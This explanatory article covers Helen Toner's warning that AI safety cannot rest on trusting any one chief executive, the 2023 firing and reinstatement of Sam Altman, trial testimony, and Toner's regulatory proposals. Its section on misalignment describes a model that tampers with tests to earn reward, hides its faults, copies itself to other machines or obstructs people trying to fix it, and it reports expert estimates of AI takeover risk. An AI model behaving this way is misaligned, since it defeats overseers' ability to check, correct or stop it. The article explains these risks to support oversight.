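# Helen Toner's warning that AI safety cannot rest on trusting chief executives

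## Toner's remark and the background to it

In November 2026 Helen Toner told the technology news site The Verge that "we're screwed" if the plan for AI safety depends on trusting any one person. AI safety here means keeping very capable AI systems from doing serious harm, including irreversible harm. Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington. She had unusual grounds for a view on the subject, because three years earlier she was one of four OpenAI directors who voted to fire the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. He had his job back within days.

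Only a few people run the few companies that build the most capable AI systems, and some of them describe their own product as a possible danger to everyone. If one of these leaders makes a bad decision, a board of directors, the company's published promises, employees who speak up, or the law might in principle stop it. Toner's remark matters to the extent that these checks would fail in practice.

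### What the remark claims

Toner's claim is conditional. In this remark, she does not say whether the present plan depends on one person, and she accuses nobody of lying. Her claim applies to any one person, so it could be true even if every chief executive in the industry were honest.

A safety plan that relies on trusting chief executives can fail even if they are honest. An honest leader can underestimate a danger because the evidence is poor or because subordinates report good news and withhold bad news. Another may see the danger clearly but go ahead anyway, believing that a more careless rival would otherwise get there first. Leaders also leave, and a successor may be less trustworthy but will have the same powers.

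Small error rates add up quickly over repeated decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that a chief executive has a 95% chance of getting each truly dangerous decision right and faces ten of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is about 60%. Adding a second body that catches four out of every five mistakes raises that chance to about 90%. But the gain depends on the second body having its own sources of information, because a board that hears only what the chief executive tells it will tend to be wrong on the same occasions.

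The word "depends" is important in Toner's claim, because every company trusts its chief executive to some degree and she does not rule that out. A plan uses trust without depending on it if somebody else would discover a wrong decision in time and could reverse it.

One could reject the claim by arguing that a particular leader is so reliable that no check would improve matters, but few people would say this of anyone. A more serious objection is that mistakes are usually recoverable. Most firms let one person make the big decisions and correct any mistakes afterwards. They do well enough, partly because committees can be slow and can block good decisions as well as bad ones. Whether the same approach suits AI depends on whether anyone could still correct its worst mistakes.

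### Helen Toner

Toner, an Australian, came to AI from policy and security studies and has not worked as an AI developer. According to CSET, she earned a degree in chemical engineering and a diploma in languages at the University of Melbourne, and later a master's in security studies at Georgetown. As a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI. She then lived in Beijing and studied the Chinese AI industry as a research affiliate of Oxford University's Center for the Governance of AI.

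Toner has worked at CSET since its founding in 2019. She succeeded Dewey Murdick as interim executive director on 2 September 2025. CSET still described her as interim when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 April 2026, but by August 2026 it listed her as executive director.

Much of her work concerns competition between the United States and China, and there too she has been unwilling to take companies at their word. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, she discussed a reported deal to send hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates. She said the companies argue that China will make the sale if America does not. Her interviewer objected that China cannot make the chips. Toner agreed, and called the argument "totally disconnected from the reality of what they can do."

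In 2021 Toner joined the board of the charity that controls OpenAI. Its directors owe their duty to the charity's mission, not to investors. In November 2023 she and three other directors fired Sam Altman. "Our goal in firing Sam was to strengthen OpenAI," she told the Wall Street Journal a few weeks later (Fortune, 2023). She was blunter the next year, when she said that the four could no longer believe what Altman told them and that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

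This history gives Toner direct experience of trying to overrule a chief executive. It also makes her a party to the dispute, and readers who think the board behaved badly in 2023 will discount what she says about Altman. They can still accept the claim she made to The Verge, which does not depend on any premise about Altman. If anything, the ChatGPT episode supports the narrower point about information, because a board that learns of a product from social media cannot catch a mistake in the decision to launch it.

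### Frontier companies, misalignment and loss of control

Frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Such a model starts as a program with an enormous number of adjustable numerical values, which computers change little by little during training until the program predicts text well. Further training rewards it for output that people or automatic checks approve of. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method, people compare a model's answers and the training pushes the model towards the ones they preferred.

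Developers train an AI model by rewarding behaviour, and they infer its aims from what it does rather than writing them in directly. Misalignment occurs when that inference fails and the model pursues aims its developers did not intend. For example, if a company rewards a model whenever its software passes a set of tests, the model may learn to write good software, or it may learn to tamper with the tests. Developers who look only at the scores cannot tell which it has learned.

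Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment alone does not cause it. If a misaligned model has limited abilities and runs on machines its developers fully control, they can switch it off and retrain it, and the usual argument about cleaning up after mistakes applies. But if the model is capable enough to hide the fault, copy itself to other machines, or obstruct the people trying to fix it, the company may not get a second attempt. Toner's claim is strongest in these cases, because discovering an error does no good if nobody can reverse the decision that caused it.

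People disagree about how near this region is. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and co-creator of reinforcement learning from human feedback who joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026, thinks it may be very near. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

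Christiano's argument starts from the automation of AI research. Once AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers, any improvement in training methods yields more and better automated researchers, which can then look for the next improvement. This feedback loop could make progress very fast. OpenAI has predicted that within 18 months it might have systems that can fully automate AI research. Christiano gives a wider range, from several months to several years, and calls the evidence about the strength of the feedback loop very uncertain.

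If he is even roughly right, much of the danger would arise inside the companies, among models the public has not yet seen. Toner made a related point in a 2026 op-ed for Fortune. According to CSET's summary, she argued that oversight has to go beyond pre-release tests and cover the advanced systems that companies use internally.

### The decisions a chief executive makes or sways

Between the first plan for a model and its arrival with the public, somebody at the company has to settle a number of things:

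- What to train, and how fast. This includes how much computing power goes to the next model and how much to safety research. It also includes how hard to push on algorithms, the methods that get more ability out of the same computing power.
- How to test it. The testers need time and access. Somebody has to say in advance which result would be bad enough to cause a delay, or else argue about it afterwards with a launch date already in the calendar.
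- Whether to put the model to work inside the company, writing code or running experiments. This usually happens before release, and outsiders may know nothing of it.
- Whether to release it, to whom, and with what safeguards.
- Whether to pause: to halt a training run, withdraw a model already in use, or hold back while competitors carry on.

A chief executive rarely settles any of these alone. Safety staff run the tests, lawyers give their views, and a board committee may review the result. But the chief executive generally appoints the people in charge of the tests, sets their deadline, and strongly influences what the board hears. The chief executive can therefore shape a decision that formally belongs to someone else.

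The person with the most influence doesn't have to be the chief executive. The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*, an introduction to an interview with its reporter Hayden Field, describes departures and reorganisations at OpenAI that have concentrated power under Greg Brockman, the company's president and cofounder. Altman remains chief executive and the company's public face. Toner's objection would still apply if trust in Brockman replaced trust in Altman, which is one reason to take "any one person" literally.

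In the autumn of 2026, company leaders were discussing these decisions in public. Altman told Fortune that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves (*Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). That same week, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that AI development needs to slow down. Both men may well have meant it, but a sincere wish to slow down is a weak safeguard when each company fears that the others will not, and when a chief executive can drop the policy he announced.

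Three weeks later, Altman argued in an interview with Politico that the benefits of AI justify accepting some harm, and said that a gap remained between OpenAI and Anthropic on regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). This does not contradict what he said in September, and societies also accept some harm from cars and medicines. But a company deciding whether to release a model has to decide how much harm is acceptable, and the people who would bear that harm may set a different limit than its chief executive would.

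They would also want to know how large the risk is. At a New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not estimate it, according to Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*. Former insiders at the same hearing warned that loss of control was more likely than not, and a former OpenAI researcher compared current safety fixes to duct tape that will later fall off. People who quit over safety are not a random sample of AI researchers, so their odds deserve some caution. The companies' inability to give an estimate is harder to discount. Even a well-intentioned chief executive who weighs benefit against harm without knowing how large the harm might be is relying on personal judgement.

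When he opened the 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 10 November, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power from people, at about 10% over the next year, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a higher figure from him, "maybe 20 percent", for the broader risk that within a year misalignment stops people from going about life normally, whether through death, enslavement or collateral damage. For a world that builds AI as quickly and easily as it can, he spoke of "something like a coin flip", but he attached no date to that estimate, so it is not directly comparable with the other two.

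These are one expert's judgements, not measurements. They bear on Toner's claim because Christiano tied the odds to the pace of development, which is a central decision for any frontier company. Constantin quotes him as saying of the companies' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now". Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports that Christiano also spoke of the need to be able to slow AI down or stop it.

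Wilkins finds all this hard to square with a seat on OpenAI's board, and asks why someone who believes it would not spend every waking hour dismantling the machines. Christiano had explained in September that he joined because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion. To accept that answer, outsiders have to trust his motives and his influence, neither of which they can easily check. He seems to have recognized this, since he wrote in the same statement that the rest of the world should judge OpenAI, and every other AI developer, by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

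## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the firing of Sam Altman, 2015 to 2023

The board that Christiano joined in 2026 succeeded the one that dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Four of OpenAI's six directors made that decision, but Altman returned about five days later. He did so even though OpenAI's founders had designed the board for this kind of conflict, giving it the power to dismiss the chief executive and giving no investor the power to dismiss the directors.

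### A charity in charge of a company

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a charity in 2015, when the leading AI laboratory, DeepMind, belonged to Google. The founders thought a company answerable to shareholders should not be the one to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter against a later restructuring, collects the founding documents. Under them, the charity exists to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and building AGI is only one means to that end. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that has similar values, and start helping it, if that project gets close to AGI first.

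Donors gave $130.5 million. By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need billions, largely for computing power, so they put a company underneath the charity. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company and announced these terms:

- Investors and employees could own stakes in the company, but their returns had a ceiling. For the first investors it was 100 times what they put in, so $10 million could earn at most $1 billion. Anything above the ceiling went to the charity.
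- The charity's board controlled the company. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the charter came first, even if that cost them their whole stake. The paperwork opened with this warning in a big purple box.
- Only a minority of directors could hold a stake. Where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission, only directors without a stake could vote.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could enforce the directors' duty to the mission. Microsoft, the main investor, put in $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion in total by 2024. According to The Fletcher School, it got a share of the capped profits but no seat on the charity's board. Altman presented the arrangement as a strength, telling Congress in May 2023 that the charity's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors." The charity still controls the company, under terms that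 OpenAI revised in October 2025 and describes in *Our structure*.

The 2019 announcement describes voting rules and profit caps in some detail but does not explain how the directors would find out what the company was doing. Perhaps this did not seem urgent when OpenAI had about 100 employees and three of its eight directors worked there.

By November 2023 the staff had grown several times over and the board had shrunk to six. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Brockman, who also chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outside directors were Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Other directors had left in quick succession for unrelated reasons, so the board's independence at the time of the vote was partly accidental. Sutskever later said in a deposition that he had been considering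 removing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not been feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

### Five days in November

Much of what outsiders know about the preparations for Altman's firing comes from a lawsuit. Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026 (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Toner testified that the firing began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's (2026) courtroom report for The Verge.

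The outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. He said in his deposition that he did not send it to Altman because Altman would have found a way to make the discussions disappear. Toner said on the TED AI Show podcast in May 2024 that the four had told almost nobody except their lawyers because they expected Altman to do everything in his power to stop them.

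They voted on Thursday 16 November, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, a summary of the trial evidence. On a board of six, they needed every one of their votes. They told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that evening, but did not warn Altman or Microsoft.

On Friday the directors said in a statement that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board in doing its job (OpenAI (2023)). They gave no examples. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, though they expected him to stay on as an employee and report to the new chief executive. Fortune (2023) reported that he quit within hours. By that night three more people had quit, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki (SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023)).

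Over the weekend the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that letting this happen would be contrary to its mission. Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever, who was there, confirmed the gist of her reply in his deposition and recalled her putting it more directly. He also described a brief discussion with Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the merger and the other directors were more open to it, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the idea went no further.

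Many employees found Toner's answer outrageous. Yet OpenAI had written in 2019 that it was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation even if investors got nothing. Her answer was a defensible reading of the founding documents, which rank the mission above the company. It was also a disastrous thing to say to executives who were trying to keep the staff from leaving, and the staff cited it in their letter to the board.

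Within two days, the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a cofounder of the streaming site Twitch. Meanwhile, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offered Altman and Brockman a new subsidiary to run, with a job there for every OpenAI employee who wanted one.

By Monday 20 November most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to take up that offer. More than 750 people signed, about 95% of the workforce. They demanded that the board reinstate Altman and Brockman, and that all the directors resign after appointing two new independent ones. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman three or four days earlier, also signed. He wrote on Twitter that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. At the trial he said he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, as Fortune (2026) reported.

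By Wednesday Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, also joined. In return for the outgoing directors' resignations, Altman came back without his board seat, and the new directors commissioned an outside investigation of the affair. He regained the seat in March 2024, when the investigation was over.

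### How a lawful vote failed

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned their decision. They reversed it because most of the company's employees were about to leave.

Money was one reason the staff wanted Altman back. Many employees held stakes in the company and expected to sell some of them soon in a tender offer, a sale of employees' shares to outside investors. Legal scholars call such employees "superstakeholders" because they may care more about profit than about the mission (term cited in Fried and Reiter, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, 2026). OpenAI's staff had all signed the agreement with the purple box, which obliged them to accept losses for the sake of the mission but could not oblige them to stay at the company.

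On the podcast, Toner said that people also signed because they loved their teams, cared about the work, and feared what Altman might do to those who had opposed him if he returned. She also said that staff heard they had only two options, Altman's immediate return with a board of his choosing or the end of the company, though the eventual settlement was neither. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a claim-by-claim review on the forum LessWrong, accepts that these motives explain part of the letter but still counts it as modest evidence that the board was wrong. That seems fair, since almost everyone signed and the signatures therefore don't distinguish people who admired Altman from people who were worried about money.

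Microsoft's offer made the threat to quit credible. Quitting in protest is normally risky, and nobody can be sure that the others will follow. Once a rich company had promised everybody a job, the signatories had much less to lose by leaving and could expect their colleagues to join them. The offer also took away the board's last resort, which was to let OpenAI close. Closing it would not have stopped the research, because the researchers would have resumed it inside Microsoft, where no charity would oversee them.

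Murati testified in 2026 that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, recalled Nadella saying at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she called terrifying. Microsoft was able to influence the outcome without a vote on the board.

The directors also hurt their case by staying silent. Staff complained in their letter that, despite many requests, the directors had "never provided any written evidence", although the directors had 52 pages of it. Sutskever was worried about leaks, and most of his screenshots came from Murati, who was in a delicate position. According to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, she privately supported the decision to remove Altman while talking to him about coming back. She said under oath that the board had not followed a process people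 could trust.

Without the evidence, employees had to choose between a leader they knew and directors most of them rarely saw. Sutskever misjudged the staff despite having worked alongside them for years. He said in his deposition that he had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

### The allegations and Altman's replies

Toner's charge against Altman rests on many incidents taken together. "A phrase we used was 'a pattern of behavior,'" she testified, referring to his honesty and his resistance to oversight. She had said earlier on the podcast that Altman could always give an innocent explanation for any single incident. A pattern is hard for outsiders to check, but she gave four examples, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

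No one disputes that the board learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Altman replies that OpenAI released it in November 2022 as a low-key research project, that developers had already had access to the underlying model for about eight months, and that he had discussed a general release plan with the board. The staff did not expect much either. When some of them bet on how many people would use ChatGPT, the highest guess was 100,000. The LessWrong review rates the claim as true but not clearly serious, because nobody has produced a rule or an instruction from the board that Altman broke.

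At the trial, Toner said she had not been surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, and that she had concluded Altman was not motivated to help it do its job. Zilis, who was also a director at the time, said the entire board had voiced "extreme concern", and that this was the first worry about Altman she had raised internally. She is close to Musk, whose lawyers called her as a witness and represented her, but she took no part in the firing and sent Altman a sympathetic message afterwards. Altman may well not have known that ChatGPT would be enormous, but their testimony shifts the complaint to how he kept the board informed. A chief executive who alone judges what is big enough to mention controls what his board can oversee.

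Toner says Altman did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies, while he "constantly" claimed to have no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI said in February 2024 that putting the fund in his name was the quickest way to get started, that the arrangement was always temporary, and that he had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. By April he no longer owned it.

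The LessWrong reviewer looked for a public statement by Altman that he had no financial interest in OpenAI and could not find one. The closest was a narrower remark at a Senate hearing, "I have no equity in OpenAI", which was true. So "constantly" looks like an exaggeration, at least about his public statements. But OpenAI's explanation does not address the complaint that he kept his ownership of the fund from the board. Under the 2019 rules, a director's right to vote on some questions depended on whether he had a stake. The other directors needed to know about the fund to work out whether Altman had one, even if he did not.

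At the trial, Zilis described a related worry about a deal OpenAI had considered with Helion, a nuclear energy company with no official product yet. Altman and Brockman had both invested in Helion. Zilis said the idea of the deal "felt super out of left field".

Toner's most important example for AI safety is that Altman several times gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. In 2024 the LessWrong reviewer noted that this might be a big deal but that Toner had given no details. Two years later Murati said under oath that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, which reviews models before release. Futurism reported that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth.

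Sutskever's memo describes what appears to be the same episode, involving a model called GPT-4 Turbo, but he heard about it from Murati. He told Musk's and OpenAI's lawyers that he never spoke to Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion was at issue, and did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. Murati is therefore the only first-hand witness, and she described what Altman told her, not what he told the directors. Her account makes Toner's claim more believable but does not quite confirm it. Toner's own testimony suggests there was little to misreport, since she described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

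Her last example concerns an October 2023 research paper she co-wrote, which presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. Altman was angry, and according to Toner he began lying to other directors to get her off the board. Newspapers, citing anonymous sources, reported that he told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner gone, and that McCauley called this "absolutely false" when they asked her. Altman has said, without going into detail, that he "very significantly" disagrees with Toner's recollection.

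There was real support for removing Toner. Sutskever testified that he found the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and that he had at one point backed asking her to leave. The dispute is over whether Altman falsely claimed that McCauley also wanted her removed. If he did, it matters more than the other examples, because dismissing him took four votes, and replacing Toner with someone friendlier to him would have left the board split three to three.

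### How strong is the pattern?

When the LessWrong review appeared in 2024, its author could fairly object that the case relied largely on Toner and anonymous sources. Lawyers for Sutskever and Murati had denied that their clients approached the board to have Altman fired, and Sutskever's had called the claim "categorically false".

Sutskever has confirmed under oath that he wrote the memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, and that he thought dismissal was the right response. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman. Murati testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times (2026), *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). The jury also watched a former director who had voted for the dismissal describe a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins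 (2026), *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*).

A month before that testimony, The New Yorker published a 16,000-word investigation headlined "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" Its reporters, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, discussed it on a podcast with the legal scholar Kate Klonick (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*). They drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he ran Anthropic. Together the memos amounted to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", a phrase quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

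When Toner, Sutskever and Murati agree about an incident, they may all be relying on what Murati saw. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from her. He also repeated her accounts of several incidents without checking them with the people involved, because, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He has since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Some of the evidence comes from other people. Amodei kept his own notes, though he now runs OpenAI's main competitor. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who worked for Altman for two years, wrote publicly that Altman had always been nice to him but had lied to him on various occasions.

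Toner also got at least one thing wrong. She said on the podcast that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had fired him. Paul Graham, its cofounder, replied that they had asked Altman to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI, and would have been content with either choice. Being told to choose is arguably not far from being fired, but Graham had already disputed the word "fired" in print five months before Toner used it.

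Under oath, Altman answered the accusations in general terms, telling Musk's lawyer, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026)). The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*). The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled his directors in 2023.

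Judging by the public evidence, Altman probably told colleagues inconsistent things often enough that several of them stopped believing him. It is much less certain whether he deliberately lied to the board about safety. But directors can dismiss a chief executive without proof of a lie if they conclude that they can no longer rely on what he tells them. Altman's defenders have mostly disputed whether that conclusion was justified, not whether the four directors had reached it.

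### The law firm's review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate the firing. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary the following March but never released the report itself, a decision that Toner and McCauley later criticised in The Economist.

According to the summary, the directors' statement of 17 November had accurately described their decision and their reasons for it, and dismissing Altman was within their broad discretion. But they had acted in a hurry, without telling key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not foreseen that the firing would destabilise the company. The cause was a loss of trust, not concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. This is compatible with Toner's account, since she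 has always denied that a technical advance frightened the board.

WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This is a narrow finding, though OpenAI's leaders could treat it as vindication. If "mandate" has its legal sense, as the LessWrong reviewer thinks it probably does, the lawyers concluded only that the board was not obliged to dismiss him. That would be true even if he had repeatedly misled the directors.

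At least five directors who had presumably read the full report then kept Altman in the job, which is some evidence in his favor. Two of them, Taylor and Summers, had chosen the law firm and overseen its work, and they owed their seats to the settlement that brought him back. That does not prove bias, and the outgoing directors had asked both men to serve. Still, the public has only a summary that one side wrote. Zilis testified that what troubled her most about the aftermath was that the public had not learned from the investigation what really happened.

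### Poor execution or a weak position

Many people who followed the affair think that a nonprofit board can check a chief executive and that this one failed because it was careless. There is plenty of evidence for this view. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. His memo suggested several people the directors might want to talk to, but he did not know whether anyone had. The directors dismissed the industry's most famous executive during preparations for a share sale, gave a one-paragraph explanation, and chose an interim successor who soon wanted him back. The LessWrong reviewer adds that every board needs the support of key staff and investors, so the limit OpenAI's directors ran into was not unusual.

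Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard argue in their paper that mission-minded directors may do too much, as well as being too timid towards investors, which is the usual worry. Nobody can replace such directors, and nothing rewards them for getting it right. Fried and Reiter draw a comparison with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced an end to sales through its Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value in the ensuing fight, and then gave the licensee everything it needed to go on selling in perpetuity.

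Fried and Reiter see the same result at OpenAI. The firing nearly wiped out the company and its investors, Altman got his job back and eventually his board seat, and the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety later left for ventures that could compete with OpenAI. Their account of the consequences is hard to fault, but their general argument rests on two companies. They also treat the firing as at least partly an attempt to enforce the safety mission, whereas WilmerHale attributed it to lost trust, and they leave open what a more restrained board should have done about a chief executive it no longer believed.

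Some of the directors' mistakes followed from their position. They had no staff to investigate for them, and they expected Altman to move against them if he heard of an inquiry. So they worked in secret and relied on what two executives gave them. The secrecy ruled out most of the checking that WilmerHale later faulted them for skipping, and it meant no one outside their group had heard their case before the announcement. A board with its own investigators and a regular right to question employees could have checked Murati's accounts in October without anyone thinking it unusual.

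The board was responsible for other mistakes. Once Altman knew he was out, it had much less reason for secrecy, but it still gave the staff no examples of what he had done. The directors may have been protecting Murati, but they could have described an incident or two without naming her, or asked her permission to name her before making her chief executive.

Better execution would have improved the directors' chances, but the staff would still have had a financial interest in Altman's return, and Nadella could still have offered everyone a job. Even if the directors had published a careful, well-documented case on the Friday, they would have needed hundreds of employees to risk a large payout and to trust directors they hardly knew over their own chief executive. Some might have done so. But if a board can dismiss the chief executive only when the staff agree, it has much less power than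 OpenAI's founding documents suggest, and it has the least power against a popular leader who also controls most of what the directors hear.

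## Toner's case for outside oversight and the objections, 2024 to 2026

After November 2023 Toner concluded that no frontier AI company can reliably oversee itself, and over the next two years she worked out what governments should do about it. She first made the case in The Economist on 26 May 2024, with Tasha McCauley, who had voted with her to dismiss Altman.

### An exchange in The Economist

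When Toner and McCauley joined OpenAI's board, both were "cautiously optimistic" that other companies could copy its structure. In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) wrote that experience had convinced them that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives." They argued that if any company could have governed itself while building advanced AI, it would have been OpenAI, given how its founders had set it up. Since self-governance hadn't worked there, they concluded that governments should start building regulation now.

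That is a lot to conclude from one company. OpenAI had unusual weaknesses in 2023, including an upcoming share sale and a rich partner offering every employee a job. At a company without them, the board's decision might have stood. But Toner and McCauley claimed only that self-governance is not *reliable*, and one clear failure at a company designed to prevent it is decent evidence for that.

Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024) reports that the former board members also stood by the decision to remove Altman and cited senior leaders who had accused him of creating a "toxic culture of lying". They wrote that his return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff "bode ill for the OpenAI experiment in self-governance".

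Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back, replied in the same magazine four days later. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) summarises their answer. They cited the WilmerHale review, which had found that concern about product safety did not cause the firing. They said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of working with him. They added that OpenAI had a new safety committee, had made voluntary commitments to the White House, and supported "effective regulation of artificial general intelligence".

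The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, called the core of the reply a strawman because it rebuts the idea that an immediate safety concern set off the firing. Toner's complaint was that the board could not believe what Altman told it. Taylor and Summers addressed that complaint by vouching for his candour, but directors can more easily tell whether a chief executive answers their questions than whether he leaves things out. Toner had made this point on a podcast the same week, saying that the chief executive is a board's "main source of information about the company" (quoted in BGR).

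The two sides were closer on whether to regulate than they sounded, since both said they wanted regulation. But Taylor and Summers listed only safety steps that OpenAI had chosen for itself, and Toner and McCauley had just argued that such steps give way under commercial pressure. Outsiders also cannot count on the same directors staying to oversee those steps. Summers left the board in November 2025 for reasons unrelated to AI, as Metz (2025) reported in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*.

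### What Toner asked Congress to do

Toner gave a fuller version of the argument to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 17 September 2024. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) described a mismatch between how consequential the companies expect their technology to be and how seriously they treat its safety. She said many of the scientists building it expected AI roughly as smart as a human within 10 or 20 years, and some expected it within one to three. She also quoted the companies' own chief executives on the danger. Amodei estimated a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", and Altman described the bad case as "lights out for all of us".

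Toner said there is no agreed method for measuring how risky a model is, so nobody can say how much testing is enough. The companies also need billions of dollars from investors and have to look like the most exciting place to work. As a result, she said, the launch date at some of them determines how much safety work gets done, when it should be the other way round. "Imagine if rocket launches were planned the same way," she told the senators. She said her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

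She proposed these measures, which she called light-touch:

- Transparency requirements. Developers of high-stakes systems would have to disclose their training data, their tests of what a model can do and how safe it is, their internal use of models, and any incidents. They would also disclose their safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This would narrow the information gap between the companies and the government.
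- Public funding for safety research and for the science of measuring AI, so that there is something better than a company's own judgement to test a model against.
- Audits by third parties, required for some systems, with a federal authority to license the auditors. Without them, lawmakers have to take the companies' word. An auditor can also look at confidential material that a company would never publish.
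- Whistleblower protections for safety concerns that existing law does not cover.
- Faster hiring of technical experts into government.
- Clearer liability for harm, to give developers and the businesses that use their models a financial reason to take reasonable care.
- Groundwork for stronger oversight later, which Congress could bring in quickly or slowly as AI advances.

Nearly everything on this list helps outsiders find out what is happening inside the company, but much less of it would let them stop anything. An auditor's bad report delays a release only if a law requires it, and a court awards damages after the harm, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. Toner seems to have accepted this for the time being. She told the senators that she did not know how long there was to prepare, and a government that cannot yet measure the risk would struggle to decide which releases to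 block. Two years later, the last item on her list looks the most urgent because automated AI research may be close.

The companies had two standard objections to regulation. They said it was too early because the science of safety was immature. Toner replied that this had not stopped them from building more capable systems and selling them to hundreds of millions of people. They also said that regulation would let China take the lead. She thought this argument much weaker than it looks, because China was already regulating AI, faced economic difficulties, and was "far from being poised to overtake the United States". This 2024 judgement is the part of her testimony most likely to become outdated.

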